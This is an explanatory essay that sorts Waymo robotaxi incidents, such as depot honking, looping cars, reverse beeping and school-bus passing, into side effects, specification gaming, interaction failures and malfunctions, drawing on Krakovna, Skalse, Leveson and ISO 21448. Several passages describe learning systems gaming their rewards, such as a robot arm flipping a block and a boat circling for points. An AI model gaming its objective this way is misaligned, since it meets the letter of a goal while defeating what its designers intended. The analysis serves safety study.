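A side effect occurs when software does what its designers specified but causes harm that the specification didn't address. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) lists avoiding side effects among five research problems for machine learning and attributes such accidents to a "wrong objective function", meaning the designers gave the system the wrong goal. The usual example is a cleaning robot that knocks over a vase because its goal covers only the cleaning. According to *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021), complex environments contain so many kinds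 of "vases" that designers are unlikely to be able to set a penalty for each. One partial remedy is to have the robot treat its stated goal as incomplete.

In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define the term as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". In one of their examples, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and rewarded it for how high the bottom of the red block was. The arm flipped the red block upside down instead of stacking it.

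There is also a mathematical definition. Let P be the score that a way of behaving is expected to earn on the stated objective, and T its expected score on what the designers really want. Skalse, Howe and colleagues, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call the stated objective unhackable if a change from behaviour a to behaviour b can never raise P while lowering T:

if P(b) > P(a), then T(b) ≥ T(a).

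An objective that counts only bumps avoided fails this test. If honking all night prevents one extra bump a year, it raises P but lowers T, which also includes the neighbours' sleep. The cleaning robot's objective fails too if the robot can clean faster by breaking vases. So the formula does not separate side effects from gaming, which requires asking whether the system achieved its purpose.

In an interaction failure, a system as a whole behaves unacceptably even though each of its parts behaves acceptably. The engineer Nancy Leveson describes one at a chemical reactor in England in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems*. The programmers had been told that if anything in the plant went wrong, the computer should sound an alarm and leave all the controls as they were. Somebody had just added a catalyst, and the computer had only begun to increase the flow of cooling water, when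 it received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil. As specified, it sounded the alarm and left the water at a low flow. The reactor overheated and discharged its contents into the air.

Leveson argues that most accidents involving software are of this type, with the software doing exactly what its engineers intended. The sociologist Charles Perrow had called them system accidents and blamed them on parts that can interact in ways nobody planned and on tight coupling, which means that a change in one part quickly affects the others. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, think Perrow was too pessimistic in treating such accidents as inevitable, because designers can often loosen the coupling. Air traffic controllers, for instance, keep aircraft far enough apart to leave time to correct a mistake.

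### The car industry's version

ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), is a standard for carmakers that covers hazards arising without a malfunction. An older series, ISO 26262, covers faults in a car's electrical and electronic systems and is based on the assumption that the car would be safe if it worked as intended. ISO 21448 does not rely on that assumption. A car without such faults can still be dangerous because its specification is incomplete (an "insufficiency of specification") or because its technology is not good enough for the job (a "performance insufficiency"). Either one causes trouble only under particular circumstances, called a "triggering condition".

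ISO (2022) gives the example of an emergency braking system that mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes on the highway. The brakes work, but the recognition software is not accurate enough. None of the four kinds of failure is specific to this problem. If a car circles because it keeps mistaking a shadow for an obstacle, "malfunction" is the nearest label, even though the code may be running as written.

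In the standard's terms, the honking came from an "insufficiency of specification", and the "triggering condition" was a crowded depot. But the standard covers the risk of harm, so it may not apply to noise that only keeps people awake.

### The honking

The honking in the San Francisco lot is best described as a side effect. The rule to honk at reversing cars worked as written, but it did not account for the noise. Waymo had not anticipated how often the rule would apply in its own lots. Krakovna and colleagues describe mistakes like this as "details that simply never occurred to the designer".

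Some of the honking was also an interaction failure. A single Waymo parked among cars with human drivers would still honk at every driver who backed towards it, so part of the noise did not depend on other robotaxis. The chain reaction required a queue of Waymos. Honking and backing away are both sensible for a car that is about to be hit, but each Waymo that did so backed towards the next one, which then responded the same way.

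Tung noticed that the honking got worse when the cars were bunched up in the lot or the queue extended into the street, according to NewsNation. With a few car lengths between them, one car could have reversed without making the next one honk.

The update of 13 August makes the later honking harder to classify. If Waymo's new rule was that horns stay silent inside the lot, the cars that honked in the street were again following a rule that was too narrow. If the rule was that Waymo cars never honk at one another, those cars were malfunctioning, though the honks would have sounded the same.

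### The loops

One famous case of specification gaming looks much like the robotaxis' loops. In the boat-racing game Coast Runners, researchers gave a learning program points for hitting green blocks along the course. They wanted it to finish the race quickly, but it learned to steer the boat in circles and hit the same blocks repeatedly.

The resemblance is probably superficial. Every lap raised the boat's score, whereas in a textbook route planner every lap adds time and makes the score worse. Johns's car could have been gaming its objective only if some part of its software scored better by circling. A motion planner that rewarded smooth, steady driving and heavily penalized stopping might do this, but there is no evidence that Waymo's does.

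The "routing issue" alert fits all the other candidate causes, which fall into different classes. A wrong map entry would be a malfunction, if the map counts as part of the software. Detecting an obstacle that wasn't there would be a performance insufficiency. If the route planner kept choosing the best exit and the motion planner kept rejecting an unsafe gap, each would have worked correctly, and the loop would be an interaction failure inside one car.

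A long loop probably also required a second fault, in how the car tracked its failed attempts. ISO 21448 calls this a multiple-point functional insufficiency, meaning that weaknesses in different parts cause trouble only in combination. Waymo could therefore have stopped the long loops by fixing either part. It did not tell Ars Technica whether the update was local or general, which would have been a useful clue.

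Even a published cause might not settle the classification. Leveson discusses an American Airlines jet that crashed near Cali, Colombia, in 1995 after a pilot typed "R" instead of "ROZO" into the navigation computer and the aircraft turned towards mountains. She lists seven explanations that each fully account for the turn, including a careless pilot, a chart that did not match the computer, poor training and the lack of an international standard for navigation data. Similarly, if the exit in Scottsdale was closed, one engineer might blame the map, another the car's lack of memory of failed attempts, and a third whoever closed the exit without telling Waymo.

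### Beeping and dead ends

None of the four kinds describes the beeping in Santa Monica very well. The cars were supposed to make a sound in reverse, and federal law required one. ISO 21448 calls this intended behaviour and notes that it may not match what a driver expects, though in this case the neighbours, rather than a driver, hadn't expected it.

The beeping may have begun as a side effect, if nobody thought about sleeping neighbours when choosing the sound and the site. It is harder to call it a side effect after residents complained, because Waymo then knew about the noise, reduced some of it and kept running the lots at night. The company was weighing the neighbours' sleep against its service, and the city thinks it gave their sleep too little weight. Testing the software cannot resolve this disagreement, because it is about what the cars and lots are for.

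The visits to Battleview Drive look like an interaction failure. Leveson writes that it is meaningless to call a valve safe without knowing what plant it is in. Likewise, watching a single Waymo turn around in a cul-de-sac would not reveal the problem, which was the number of cars. The 15th Avenue case is less clear. Waymo had picked that street for testing and apparently kept sending cars there, so it intended at least some of the visits.

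The jam in San Francisco's North Beach was partly an interaction failure and partly a malfunction. According to Waymo's statement in California Insider's *Waymo Vehicle ‘Standoff’ in San Francisco Street Exposes a Weakness*, two empty cars touched at low speed "while making a multi-point turn on a congested dead end street". The cars themselves added to the congestion. But a car should not touch another while turning, even on a crowded street, so at least one of them probably misjudged the space or the other's movement.

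These classifications are provisional, and internal records could change most of them:

| Case | Best fit now | Evidence that would change it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Honking in the lot | Side effect | An earlier requirement that horns stay silent in depots: malfunction |
| Honking in the queue | Side effect and interaction | An August requirement that Waymos never honk at each other: malfunction |
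| The two loops | Unknown | A coding or map error: malfunction. Two planners working as specified: interaction. A score that rose with each lap: gaming |
| Beeping in Santa Monica | Intended behaviour with a cost to neighbours | Logs of a car reversing repeatedly without managing to park: malfunction |
| 15th Avenue | Interaction, partly intended | Proof that Waymo had already taken the street off its list: malfunction |
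| Battleview Drive | Interaction | A limit on cars per street that the software ignored: malfunction. A score that rewarded crowding where nobody wanted a ride: gaming |

### Is it just a bug?

Many programmers would object that this is an ordinary bug, and that somebody wrote a rule for the horn and forgot about parking lots. Software has always had mistakes like that, and saying the cars followed their objectives too literally makes an oversight sound like a discovery about artificial intelligence. It could also flatter Waymo, because "the car did what it was designed to do" sounds better than "we got it wrong".

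Part of the objection is technical. Krakovna and colleagues worry about gaming because a better learning algorithm may find loopholes that a weaker one would miss. The honk rule, as Waymo has described it, has a trigger and a response but no search for loopholes. ISO also concedes that one could interpret the insufficiencies its standard addresses as systematic faults, which is close to calling them bugs.

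An incomplete specification and faulty code need different remedies, although designers are equally responsible for both and calling the honking a bug is fine in conversation. *Applying Systems Thinking to System Safety Requirements*, a set of slides, attributes most software-related accidents to flawed requirements and warns that making the software "correct" will not make it safer in those cases. An engineer who tested the horn against its specification in July 2024 would have found that it passed. Waymo had to change the rule, a step that ISO 21448 calls a functional modification.

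Waymo also adjusts its cars' priorities when nothing is broken. Chris Ludwick, one of its directors, said in The Wall Street Journal's *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025) that the company has been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive" because cars that are too passive disrupt traffic. Waymo decided that the cars had been giving caution too much weight compared with keeping traffic moving. Such a change can have side effects. Marc Schreiber, a pedestrian, told the newspaper that a Waymo caught him off guard by accelerating as soon as he had walked past the front of it.

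Waymo's school-bus correction of 2025 may have left the problem in place because it was the wrong remedy. Austin's school district reported five more incidents in November, after Waymo had said its updates were done, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Some of those cars may still have been waiting for the final correction. Or Waymo may have repaired the software's predictions when it needed to change the rule so that a stopped car would never move to clear the road while a school bus's red lights were flashing.
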